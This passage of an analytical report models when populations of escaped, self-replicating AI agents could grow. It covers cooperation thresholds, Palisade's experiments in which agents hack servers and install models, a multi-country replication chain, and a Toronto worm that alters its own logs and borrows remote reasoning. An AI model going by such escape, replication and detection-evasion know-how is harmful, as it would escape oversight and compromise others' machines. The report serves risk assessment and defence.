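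Investigators could apply this method to agents if they could tell which had escaped from a developer and which had been started by other agents. Population size alone would not be enough, because a steady population of 100 agents could mean an R of 0.9 with ten escapes per generation or an R of 0.5 with 50. In the first case, removing existing agents more effectively could greatly reduce the population. In the second, half of the agents in each generation are new escapes, so preventing escapes would be more urgent.

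### Choosing what "self-sustaining" means

These examples show why "self-sustaining" needs a definition before a threshold can be derived. So far it has meant an R above 1. Other definitions lead to very different requirements, as the table shows for a hypothetical agent with one-hour attempts, a ten-hour survival time and one new agent per success. The table uses the basic growth equation, without the corrections for early endings or slow starts.

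| Definition | R | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents persist with ten new escapes per generation | 0.9 | 9% |
| The expected population grows without outside help | Above 1 | Above 10% |
| At least one line from ten founders survives with 95% probability | 1.35 | 13.5% |
| A line from one founder survives with 50% probability | 2 | 20% |
| A line from one founder survives with 95% probability | 20 | Impossible |

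The agent cannot meet the last requirement because it has time for only ten attempts, so its R cannot exceed 10. To meet it, the agent would have to survive for at least 20 hours.

Cohen and colleagues faced a similar choice. They call malaria transmission "endemic" if it would continue without imported cases. They propose a separate category, "controlled non-endemic malaria", for places where transmission would stop without imports but imported cases still cause many local ones. They argue that health programmes must define their goals clearly before they can forecast their costs accurately. A population of 100 agents with an R of 0.9 would belong in a category like "controlled non-endemic".

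A definition might also need to include size. Thompson and colleagues compare defining a severe epidemic by the number of people infected at once, the total number infected, and the length of the outbreak. Plague killed most of the English village of Eyam in 1665–1666, but models suggest no more than about 30 people had it at the same time. Eyam's epidemic could therefore count as severe by its total infections and duration, but not by the number of people needing care at once.

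Whether R = 1 is a useful boundary for agents depends on how many agents would be dangerous. In the birth-death process, one founder's line has about a 6% chance of ever reaching ten agents at once when R is 0.9, and about a 15% chance when R is 1.1. For 100 agents at once, the chance rises from about three in a million to 9%. Crossing R = 1 therefore makes an enormous difference if defenders can deal with dozens of agents but not hundreds, but the risk doesn't change sharply there if ten agents could do serious damage.

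R > 1 remains the simplest threshold because it doesn't require estimating the number of founders or escapes. A developer that expects repeated escapes has reason to set a lower threshold. For example, keeping R below 0.5 would limit the average population to twice the number of escapes per generation.

### Constant rates, unlimited targets and identical agents

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not intend it to make precise predictions. It assumes that the loss fraction stays constant as the population grows, but a larger population might attract more attention and so lose a larger fraction of its agents. Suppose that agents succeed in 10% of hourly attempts and each success adds one agent, while the hourly loss fraction starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point for every 100 agents. The population would start with an R of 2 but level off at 500, where losses reach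 10%. The condition for initial growth would be the same, but meeting it would no longer lead to unlimited growth.

The model also assumes that hosts, stolen credentials and other resources do not become scarce, which is false for a large population. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates malicious instructions spreading between personal AI assistants through documents their users exchange. In its larger simulations with assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the instructions reached 60% to 80% of the assistants. If all assistants were equally likely to receive the next document, only 20% to 40% of contacts would then be with new targets, and R would have fallen to 20% to 40% of its starting value.

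Finally, the model uses average rates, so agents may differ only if the proportions of each kind stay fixed. Cadotte shows how those proportions can shift when copies inherit their parents' traits, because variants that replicate faster become more common even if no individual agent changes. Suppose that 990 agents have an R of 0.8 and ten have an R of 1.2, and that copies are the same kind as their parents. The average R is 0.804, and the population falls from 1,000 to about 170 over ten generations. Two generations later it reaches a low of about 157 and then starts to grow, because more than half of the agents are now the faster kind. An evaluator who stopped watching after ten generations would have concluded that the population was dying out.

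When agents act alone, their success rate q doesn't depend on the number of agents N. If they cooperate, q can rise with N, so a population that shrinks when small may grow when large.

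## Agents that cooperate: a threshold in population size

In the second half of their paper, Crawley and Tanaka let the agents work together. During each attempt time, all N agents make one joint attempt, dividing up the work and sharing what they find. The probability that it succeeds, p(N), rises with the size of the group. The growth equation becomes

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here κ is the average number of agents that a successful joint attempt adds for each existing member, so one success adds κN agents. R is now κp(N)/μ, so a larger group has a higher R even if no individual agent improves.

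Ecologists call this kind of benefit from numbers the Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In the weak form, individuals do better in larger populations, but small populations can still grow. In the strong form, a population below a critical size declines. Biologists have studied similar thresholds as a way to contain gene-edited species, because a small accidental release would die out.

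### From a search tree to a success rate

To work out how p(N) depends on N, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search. The agents choose which opening to pursue, how to get access, where to find computing power and how to set up the new agents. Each choice leads to further choices, most of them dead ends, so the possible sequences form a tree. If each extra step multiplies the number of paths by B, the work needed to search to depth d is roughly proportional to B^d. When B is 2, doubling the work lets the agents search about one step deeper.

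Some opportunities need a deeper search than others. The paper assumes that a small increase in depth always removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, at a rate ρ per step. If p_ref is the success rate at some tested depth d_ref, the probability of failure at greater depths is

1 − p = (1 − p_ref) e^(−ρ(d − d_ref))

Since depth increases only with the logarithm of the work C, this is the same as

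1 − p = (1 − p_ref)(C/C_ref)^(−ρ/ln B)

The last assumption is that useful work is proportional to the number of agents, because they explore different branches and pool their discoveries. Replacing C/C_ref with N/N_ref, and writing β for ρ/ln B, gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Crawley and Tanaka call β the collaboration gain. Doubling the population multiplies the probability of failure by 2^(−β). With β at 0.035, each doubling removes about 2.4% of the remaining failures. If 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts, 32 would succeed in 12.2%, 64 in 14.3% and 512 in 20.3%.

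The search tree does not prove that success follows this curve. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that they separately assumed a constant fraction of failures is removed, partly because this gives diminishing returns. They say that in practice researchers would estimate β from measured success rates at different group sizes.

### The critical population size

The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the critical population size:

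N_crit = N_ref [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

As before, growth is possible only if κ is larger than μ.

In the paper's illustrative example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of attempts, μ/κ is 0.20 and β is 0.035. R is then 0.5, so the group shrinks. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested up to 16 agents would see only shrinking populations, although a population of 500 of the same agents could grow.

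The exponent 1/β is about 29, so the result is extremely sensitive to the inputs. The table shows results for other values, keeping the 10% success rate for 16 agents. Only the figure of 463 is from Crawley and Tanaka, and the others are calculated from the formula. The lowest and highest values of β are the extremes that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to SEC-Bench Pro, a cybersecurity benchmark.

| μ/κ | β = 0.025 | β = 0.035 | β = 0.069 |
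|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 157 | 82 | 37 |
| 0.20 | 1,780 | 463 | 88 |
| 0.30 | 371,000 | 21,000 | 611 |

If κ is 1 and each attempt takes an hour, the three rows correspond to survival times of 6.7, 5 and 3.3 hours. Removing agents after 3.3 hours instead of 5 would raise the critical size from 463 to 21,000. The critical size differs by a factor of 10,000 between opposite corners of the table.

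The estimate of the critical size also depends on the tested group's success rate. If evaluators ran 100 trials with 16 agents and saw ten successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 5% to 18%. With μ/κ at 0.20 and β at 0.035, the critical size could then be from about 37 to 2,200 agents.

New arrivals can also carry a population past the critical size. For agents acting alone with an R below 1, a steady stream of escapes led to a stable population. For cooperating agents, that is true only if the stream is small. In the 463-agent example with κ at 1, four escapes per attempt time would maintain about 78 agents. With five, additions would exceed losses at every size, so the population would eventually pass 463 and could then grow without further escapes.

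### Gains and luck shared by the whole group

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka imagine a joint attempt that gains access, after which every member can start new agents in parallel. A flaw in a large computing service might allow this. But a stolen account with a spending limit could support only a limited number of new agents, no matter how many had helped to steal it.

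If each success added a fixed number of agents, it would add fewer agents per member in a larger group. Between 16 and 463 agents, p(N) doubles but N rises 29-fold, so R would fall by about 93% instead of doubling. A shrinking group of 16 would therefore shrink proportionally faster if it had 463 members.

Joint attempts also make luck more important. When hundreds of agents make separate attempts, good and bad luck largely cancel out, but a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. In the example, again with κ at 1, a population at the threshold has a 20% chance of growing by 80% in each attempt time and an 80% chance of shrinking by 20%, so the average change is zero. After ten attempt times, with these chances held constant, the average population would still be 463, but the median would be only about 250 because a few lucky populations pull up the average.

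For the typical population to hold steady, p(N) must be about 27.5%, which requires roughly 7,800 agents in this example. Splitting into teams that make separate attempts would make the agents' results less variable, but each team would be smaller and so less likely to succeed.

### Estimating the collaboration gain

Nobody has published a measurement of β for replication itself. Crawley and Tanaka used results from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a family of models that can run several agents in parallel. The announcement charts the performance of 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks, at five levels of reasoning effort. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw, and BrowseComp tests whether they can find obscure information on the web.

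The fitted values of β were 0.025 to 0.069 for SEC-Bench Pro and 0.113 to 0.328 for BrowseComp. Each fit used three points, but the curve had to pass through the one-agent result, so only the other two tested its shape. OpenAI did not report the number of trials or the margins of error. Crawley and Tanaka describe the fits as a consistency check and warn against extending them to larger populations.

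The gains in the headline scores were small. On SEC-Bench Pro, one agent scored 71.2% and four scored 74.3%. Those two scores alone imply a β of about 0.08, higher than any of the five fits, so the gain may have slowed between four and 16 agents.

These agents also had a far higher success rate than the 10% in the example, and the formula assumes that extra agents remove the same share of failures at both rates. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Across 260 configurations, a single agent's performance was the most reliable predictor of whether coordination helped or hurt, and additional agents were unlikely to help once that performance passed a certain level. If replication follows the same pattern, tests on agents that usually succeed could underestimate the gain for agents that usually fail.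 However, the experiment kept the computing budget fixed as the coordination structure changed, whereas each new agent in Crawley and Tanaka's model brings its own budget.

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups. Groups of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch, without Internet access. Averaged over five programs, the share of a program's tests that the rebuilt version passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 20.68% with eight, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128.

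The formula gives a β of about 0.026 for the first and last of these scores, close to the bottom of the SEC-Bench Pro range. But the separate steps give 0.008 from one agent to eight, 0.055 from eight to 32, and 0.023 from 32 to 128. In the example, an evaluator would predict a critical population of about 26 million agents from the first step and about 135 agents from the second.

On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the score rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024. The implied β is 0.061 up to 128 agents and 0.042 beyond that, so each doubling helped less after 128. These scores give credit for partial work, but a group that completes half the steps of replication has not produced a working copy.

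In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam concludes that larger teams of agents make only logarithmic or weaker gains on hard problems, which he argues is too little to drive runaway improvement in AI research. Logarithmic gains can still be enough to cross a replication threshold. Crawley and Tanaka's formula is itself roughly logarithmic near the tested group size, and the population grows once p(N) exceeds μ/κ, however slowly p(N) rises. Naam also says that some gains may stop altogether, which would matter much more for a replication threshold. He is not replying to Crawley and Tanaka, whose paper does not yet seem to have drawn a published response.

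### Bottlenecks and congestion

Crawley and Tanaka examine what happens if gains stop. A shared message channel, or an agent that checks everyone else's results, can handle only so much. They represent this by letting useful work level off:

C(N) = C_max(1 − e^(−N/N_0))

N_0 sets the population size at which p(N) begins to level off. With N_0 at 1,500 and the other values from the example, the critical population rises only from 463 to about 550. However, p(N) now has a ceiling, and if the ceiling is below μ/κ, no population can grow. For any population to grow, β must be above about 0.0259. The lowest SEC-Bench Pro fit is slightly lower, at 0.025, so the population of 1,780 agents in the table would shrink, as would any larger one.

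An earlier bottleneck would raise the minimum. If N_0 were 200, for instance, β would have to exceed 0.046, and the paper's example population could never grow. Zhan and colleagues' system has no central coordinator, which removes one likely bottleneck. The agents chose their own tasks, and in the largest group several specialised in combining other agents' work.

Too many agents might also hinder one another. *More AI Agents Won’t Necessarily Make Enterprise AI Smarter, Study Finds*, a press article from Under30CEO, describes a game from Tanaka's research group in which each agent saw a small piece of a flag and the agents had to agree on the country. Accuracy fell once there were more than about 16 agents, because competing interpretations made agreement harder.

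For such congestion, Crawley and Tanaka use

C(N) = aNe^(−N/N_0)

where a is a constant and useful work peaks at N_0 agents. With N_0 at 1,500 again, the population grows only if it is between about 761 and 2,610, and β has to exceed 0.0332 for there to be any such range. A population that passes the lower limit therefore levels off near the upper one. This variant applies only if congestion is unavoidable. If surplus agents can sit idle or form independent groups, the useful work levels off instead of falling.

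How much a group gains from extra agents depends on the task. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, which describes the same project as Kim, Gu and colleagues' paper, reports large gains on tasks the agents can do in parallel, but smaller gains or losses on tasks whose steps must follow in order. Replication involves both kinds of task, since many agents can look for usable hosts at once, but the work on any one host has a fixed order.

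### Testing larger populations gradually

Crawley and Tanaka conclude from the model that tests of a few agents cannot show that a large population is safe. They propose "ecological red teaming", testing in a controlled environment whether a population of agents could expand. Evaluators would measure how p(N) changes with group size, how many agents each success could support, and how quickly unauthorised agents are shut down.

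They combine this with "population pacing", in which a developer would increase the number of agents step by step, estimate the critical size, keep its deployments below that size, and publish the results for outside oversight. Each new model would need a new estimate. If a new model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15% in the example, the critical size would drop from 463 to about 90. A developer running 300 agents would go from below the threshold to above it without adding any agents.

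Current deployments are already far larger than the groups in published tests. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents working simultaneously on a mathematical problem, whereas the company's published cybersecurity results cover groups of at most 16. The 10,000 agents were not trying to replicate, and a large deployment counts towards N only if its members cooperate on adding more agents. But Crawley and Tanaka cite the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated unauthorised attacks, as evidence that groups can adopt harmful goals together.

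Increasing the population in small steps would require many trials. In the example, going from 16 agents to 32 raises the success rate by about two percentage points. An evaluator would need roughly 3,300 trials at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 270 trials at each size, but the evaluator would go more than half of the way to the estimated threshold without checking the sizes in between.

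Crawley and Tanaka say their toy model does not show whether any existing population is near a threshold. Larger experiments could measure p(N) more precisely, but not the loss fraction μ, which depends on defenders outside the laboratory. With β at 0.035 and κ at 1, raising μ from 0.15 to 0.30 increases the critical size from 82 to 21,000, so the safe number of agents would be unknown even if experiments measured perfectly how well the agents cooperate.

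## Palisade's hacking experiment: from measured success rates to required survival time

In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported the success rate and attempt time of agents that hack servers and install running models on them, in a study for Palisade. These two figures are enough to calculate how long an agent must survive for its population to grow. The study has no data on actual survival times because nobody tried to stop the agents.

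### The task

Most trials ran on a single server with graphics processors. The server hosted two containers, which are isolated software environments that behave like separate computers. The agent worked in one, and the other held a web application with a deliberate weakness. The agent had written instructions to break in, take full control of the target, and set up a copy of the model and its agent software there. The instructions included the target's name and address, but the agent had to find the weakness itself.

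Air and colleagues built four applications, each with a weakness from a common class:

- **Hash bypass:** the application gave out the codes that prove a user has logged in.
- **Server-side template injection:** it ran text from a support form as if the text were part of the program.
- **SQL injection:** it passed text from a search box to its database as a command.
- **Broken access control:** it trusted a browser cookie in which users could change their own access level.

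In all four, exploiting the weakness revealed a username and password for the underlying machine.

Palisade tested four of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and three releases each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B. Their results therefore measure how well they can set up another model on a hacked machine. To copy itself, a Claude or GPT agent would also have to steal its own weights and find hardware able to run them.

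A trial counted as a success if the newly installed model answered a request, whether or not it could attack another machine. Earlier work had covered only part of this process. Pan and colleagues (2025), whom Palisade cites, reported a 70% success rate for an older Qwen model, but gave it access to the target from the start.

### Success rates

The table shows the results for the hash-bypass application, which the researchers used to compare models. It leaves out trials in which the agent refused the task. The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts using the Wilson method, which Air and colleagues also use.

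| Model | Trials | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 65–90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 8–31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 2–18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 20–50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% | 22–47% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 | 13% | 5–29% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% | 10–33% |
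| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0–13% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. That increase is far too large to be due to chance. The trials cannot show whether Qwen3.6-27B is better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, because the intervals for their success rates overlap widely.

Most of the improvement came after the break-in. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 trials and transferred the weights in 32, but got the copied model to answer in only six. GPT-5 took control in 45 of 47 trials but never got the model running. Qwen agents that failed at this stage usually ran out of room in their working memory or had a transfer time out. Air and colleagues had not tuned the agent software for the task and think better software could raise the success rates. Qwen3.6-27B took control of the target in 58% of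 trials, so its success rate could rise from 33% to 58% without any improvement in its hacking.

Refusals also affect the success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 trials and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. Counting refusals as failures would lower their success rates to 15% and 7%. That might be appropriate for a population that spreads by accident, since a copy that refuses to attack produces no new copies. But refusals depended on how the researchers worded the prompt, and people who release such agents deliberately could choose the wording that works best or train the refusals out of an open-weight model. A threshold meant to cover deliberate misuse should therefore use the higher rates, which exclude refusals.

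### Copies of copies

To test whether copies could make further copies, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful replication and used it as the starting point for new trials. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of trials that started from the original machine, 9% (10 of 114) from a first-generation copy, and 6% (6 of 94) from a second-generation copy.

The decline might mean that copies are slightly worse than their parents, perhaps because the parents set them up imperfectly. However, each generation also faced different applications. Copies broke in more often than the original, taking full control in at least 94% of trials compared with 64%, and did worse only at installing the next model. Air and colleagues conclude that copies mostly keep their abilities. If the decline is real, the later rates matter more for growth, because nearly all members of a large population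 are copies of copies.

In these trials the researchers' software started each new attack. The researchers also tried a version in which the agent itself had to start its copy on the next target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 trials and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, or 6% for both. Air and colleagues describe this as close to the ordinary rates. Qwen3.5-122B's rate is a third of the 19% it achieved on the first target, but two successes are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

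### A chain through four countries

The researchers also ran the process on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt. It hacked the American machine, installed itself there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy then hacked the Indian one. Each target had a different weakness, and no human intervened. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, though the last copy could still have continued.

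This shows that the process works over real networks, but not how reliably, because Air and colleagues describe only one complete chain and give no success rate for complete chains. If every hop had a 33% chance of success and each agent had only one try, about one chain in 27 would reach the fourth machine. The agents also did not have to search for targets, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next one.

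Each agent in the chain made one copy. If agents always stopped after one success, R could never exceed 1, however skilled they were. The population can grow only if agents keep attacking after their first success, and the calculations below assume that they do.

### How long copies would have to last

When each success adds one copy, Crawley and Tanaka's formula gives the required survival time as the time per attempt divided by the success rate. Three hops took 161 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. At a 33% success rate, an agent needs three attempts per copy on average, so it must survive for about 161 minutes, or 2.7 hours.

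Uncertainty in the success rate alone gives a range of 1.9 to 4.1 hours for the required survival time. If interrupted attempts produce nothing and agents disappear at a constant rate, the central estimate rises to 3.1 hours.

The attempt time is less certain than the success rate. The 54 minutes comes from three successful attempts, but the formula needs an average that includes failures. At a 33% success rate, an agent fails twice for every success. The required survival time would be about 1.6 hours if each failure took 20 minutes, and about 4.9 hours if each took two hours, perhaps because the agent kept trying to repair a broken installation.

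If each attempt also took 54 minutes, the required survival time would be about 16 hours for Opus 4, 5.5 hours for Opus 4.5 and 1.1 hours for Opus 4.6. For Qwen3.5-122B, it would be 4.7 hours at a success rate of 19% and 14 hours at 6%. These comparisons are rough because the models may work at different speeds.

Network speed could also change the attempt time. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. In the container trials they only had to move within one server, but sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than two and a half hours.

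### Searching for usable machines

All these figures assume that every machine an agent tries is usable. The real share is unknown. Air and colleagues say only that a small fraction of Internet-facing servers have suitable graphics processors so far, and many of those would not have a weakness the agents could exploit.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 33% of usable machines and spends a full 54 minutes on each unusable one. It would need to survive for about 11 days if 1% of the machines it tried were usable, and about three years if 0.01% were.

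The table repeats the calculation with faster rejections. The usable shares and rejection times are illustrative.

| Usable share | 54 minutes per rejection | 1 minute per rejection | 1 second per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 1% | 11 days | 7.6 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 0.01% | 3 years | 21 days | 11 hours |

If 0.01% of machines are usable, the required survival time falls from three years to 11 hours when an agent can rule out each unsuitable machine in a second. Ordinary scanning software can check some properties of a machine that quickly, but not necessarily whether it has a powerful graphics processor. In a typical successful Palisade run, the agent checked the graphics processor and disk space only after logging in to the target. An agent that worked this way on the open Internet would have to break into each machine before it could rule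 that machine out for lacking a graphics processor.

Air and colleagues did not test searching at scale, which they expect to require better agent software. Their study therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the time needed per usable machine, but almost no information about the time needed to find one.

### The simulator

Palisade's public simulator lets users choose the number of targets, the network speed, the length of the outbreak and the success rate. Palisade publicised one example on X as "a ceiling". It used Opus 4.6 and an unlimited supply of targets, and reached 13,000 copies in twelve hours.

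If one agent grows steadily to 13,000 in twelve hours, the growth rate is the natural logarithm of 13,000 divided by 12, or 0.79 per hour. The population then doubles about every 53 minutes. To cancel this growth, defenders would have to remove agents at the same rate, so the average agent would last about 76 minutes.

This differs slightly from the 1.1 hours calculated above for Opus 4.6 because that calculation used the attempt time for Qwen3.6-27B. With an 81% success rate, the simulator's result corresponds to attempts of about 61 minutes if agents finish at scattered times, or about 45 minutes if they all finish together. In both cases, removal at a constant rate cancels the growth if agents survive 76 minutes on average.

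Slower removal would still greatly reduce the total. After twelve hours, about 3,900 agents would be running if they lasted ten hours on average, but only about 32 if they lasted two hours, although the population would still be growing.

The example also treats every copy as another Opus 4.6. In the experiment, Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, so its copies would replicate at Qwen's success rate. Suppose one Opus agent keeps installing Qwen at the simulated rate and each Qwen agent also makes 61-minute attempts, succeeding 19% of the time. After twelve hours without any losses, there would be about 36 Qwen agents instead of 13,000 Opus agents. The Opus agent would speed up early growth, like a steady supply of escapes, but after its removal, the population could sustain itself only if Qwen were capable enough.

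The figure of 13,000 therefore applies to a model that can replicate as well as Opus 4.6 and can also copy its own weights. An open-weight model with Opus 4.6's abilities would qualify if it needed no more hardware than Qwen does. Air and colleagues included the Claude and GPT models partly to estimate what open-weight models will achieve once they catch up.

### Objections to the experiment

Outside experts mostly accepted the results but doubted that agents would do as well outside the test environments. Futurism reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert, compared many of these environments to "soft jelly" because the researchers had planted weaknesses for the agents to find. He expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

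Air and colleagues list similar limitations. Their targets had no firewalls, limits on repeated requests, or intrusion detection. Real web applications rarely reveal login details for the underlying machine, so an attacker would usually need extra steps to reach it. If such obstacles reduced the success rate from 33% to 3.3%, the required survival time would rise from 2.7 to 27 hours. Machines that the agents could not break into at all would count as unusable.

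Other critics questioned how new the behaviour was. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, describes the agents' work as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, calls the result "more a worm with a planner attached" but considers the rapid improvement new. Live Science also points out that the agents replicated only because the researchers told them to. These points don't change the threshold, which concerns what agents could do once someone or something had set them to replicate, but they do matter for estimating how likely an outbreak is to begin. Watkins is more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks.

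The objection most relevant to survival time is that the transfers are conspicuous. O'Reilly says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would be very noticeable, and Watkins doubts that the most powerful models could spread this way at all. The formula used so far does not capture this risk of detection well, because it assumes that agents disappear at a constant rate, whether or not they succeed in replicating.

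Suppose instead that only completed transfers attract attention, and that each has a probability d of leading defenders to remove both the sender and the new copy. An agent then makes an average of R = (1 − d)/d copies that survive their own transfer. At d = 25%, R is 3. At d = 50% it is 1, and any higher detection rate makes the population shrink. A higher success rate or faster attempts would not raise R, because every success carries the same risk. A developer who measured only those two abilities could not tell whether the agent was above the threshold.

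Air and colleagues agree that defenders could notice the large transfers, the new model software and the unusual use of graphics processors. But they argue that companies working on AI move and run large models all the time, and that the agents did not all transfer or set up their copies in the same way. They also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If ten days were the average survival time and every machine were usable, Qwen3.6-27B would have an R of about 89. R would fall to 1 if only about 1.1% of machines were usable and the model spent a full attempt on each unusable one.

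The ten-day figure covers intrusions in general, though. Many intruders try to leave little trace, while these agents occupy expensive processors that the owners are probably using or paying for. Agents might be found much sooner on busy machines and much later on neglected ones.

### Whether the barriers will weaken

Palisade's researchers accept that these obstacles would stop most attempts today but expect the obstacles to weaken. According to The Decoder, they point to rapid progress in hacking and expect open-weight models to catch up soon with the most capable systems. They acknowledge that AI could also help defenders repair weaknesses, and leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

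Air and colleagues expect the number of usable machines to grow as capable models shrink and more servers have graphics processors. Qwen3.5-122B needed two high-end processors, while Qwen3.6-27B needed only one and had a higher measured success rate. They think the smaller model could also run on powerful consumer hardware. Later evidence broadly supports their expectation. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap household devices.

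Cheaper hardware could lower the required survival time more than a higher success rate on usable machines could. Raising that rate from 33% to 100% would cut the required time by two-thirds. Cheaper hardware could increase the share of machines able to run the model. If rejecting a machine takes as long as a full attempt, raising the usable share from 0.01% to 1% would cut the required time by 99%. Better hacking can also raise the usable share by opening more machines to attack, but only if those machines can run the model.

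## The Toronto worm: when only some hosts can run the model

Palisade's agents could spread only to machines with graphics processors powerful enough to run the model. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, from the University of Toronto and partner institutions, published a preprint about a worm that also spreads to machines that cannot run the model, such as office computers, printers and cameras. Copies on those machines use the model running on more powerful machines. Such a worm could take over many hosts while the number of running models falls.

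### Fifteen runs on a 33-host network

The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's Linux servers, Windows computers and connected devices. They gave each machine at least one weakness, such as an unpatched flaw or a default password. The worm used an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. In each of 15 runs, they started a single agent, told it nothing about the network, and let it operate without human help for seven days.

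On average, the worm identified the weaknesses of 31.3 hosts, took full control of 23.1 and started copies of its software on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached seven. Because the worm could alter its own logs, Guan and colleagues also inspected the machines directly for running copies.

The table follows all the attempts in the 15 runs. The percentages come from the paper's counts.

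| Stage | Attempts reaching it | Share of previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt started | 954 | – | 100% |
| Correct weakness identified | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Full control of the host | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| Copy running | 306 | 88% | 32% |

The 44% is a share of the attempts that had already found the right weakness, although the paper describes it as a share of all attempts. The most widely repeated figure, that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, has a similar problem. The worm exploited 23.1 of the 33 hosts, or 70%, and the 73.8% is a share of the 31.3 hosts whose weaknesses it had identified. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats 73.8% as a share of the network. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* presents it as the success rate of the worm's exploits, but it is about twice the real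 success rate.

The correct rate of 36% is an average over attempts, which gives more weight to hosts that were hard to take over. The worm took over the easiest host in all 15 attempts and the hardest in one of 54. Agents stopped attacking a host once they had copied themselves to it, so the hard hosts accumulated most of the failures. Averaged over hosts instead, the chance of taking control was a little under half. That average is the better estimate for a threshold calculation, which concerns a young population with many untouched targets.

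Three of the hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm used public advisories to take control of these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts. Within two weeks, owners' repairs had made Code Red's threshold harder to reach, but repairs would be less effective against a worm that keeps learning about new flaws.

### Borrowed reasoning

When the worm takes over a host, it checks whether the machine can run the model. If so, it installs the model there, and the new copy can then use it to reason for itself and for other copies. If not, it installs only the surrounding software, which sends prompts to a host that runs the model and acts on the responses. A device too weak to run the model, such as a camera, can therefore still attack other machines as long as it can reach a host that does.

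Under Crawley and Tanaka's counting rule, a host that runs the model and the devices that depend on that host count as one agent if they act as one system. The 20.4 copies per run are hosts running the worm's software, so this figure does not measure how many new agents the worm would have produced.

The main runs could not measure that number. Only five of the 33 hosts represented machines with suitable graphics processors, and the researchers did not have enough real processors to equip them in every run. All the agent's reasoning ran on a shared pool of 30 processors outside the test network. Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the agent could install the model on the five designated hosts, with real processors attached. They gave the agent full control of each host from the start, and it set up a working model and a copy of itself that used the model in 22 of 32 attempts, or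 69%. Without the requirement to install a model, copying succeeded in 94% of the same trials.

Multiplying the 36% chance of taking control by the 69% chance of installing the model gives about a 25% chance of doing both, below the 33% that Palisade measured for Qwen3.6-27B. The comparison is rough because Palisade's agents knew which machine to attack, while the Toronto worm had prepared tools for copying itself.

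The paper also states that the worm has no single point of failure, since copies that lose one source of reasoning can switch to another. But in the main runs, copies sent their queries through their parents to the first machine, which forwarded them to the pool. Shutting down that machine would have cut off every copy. The design might survive losing it once the worm has several hosts running the model, but if defenders removed all of those hosts, the copies on cameras and printers would have no model to direct them.

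### Compromises per new agent

Suppose that an agent compromises an average of A hosts before it is lost, counting those it reaches through dependent devices, and that a share g of them can run the model. If installation always works, the agent produces gA new agents, so

R = gA

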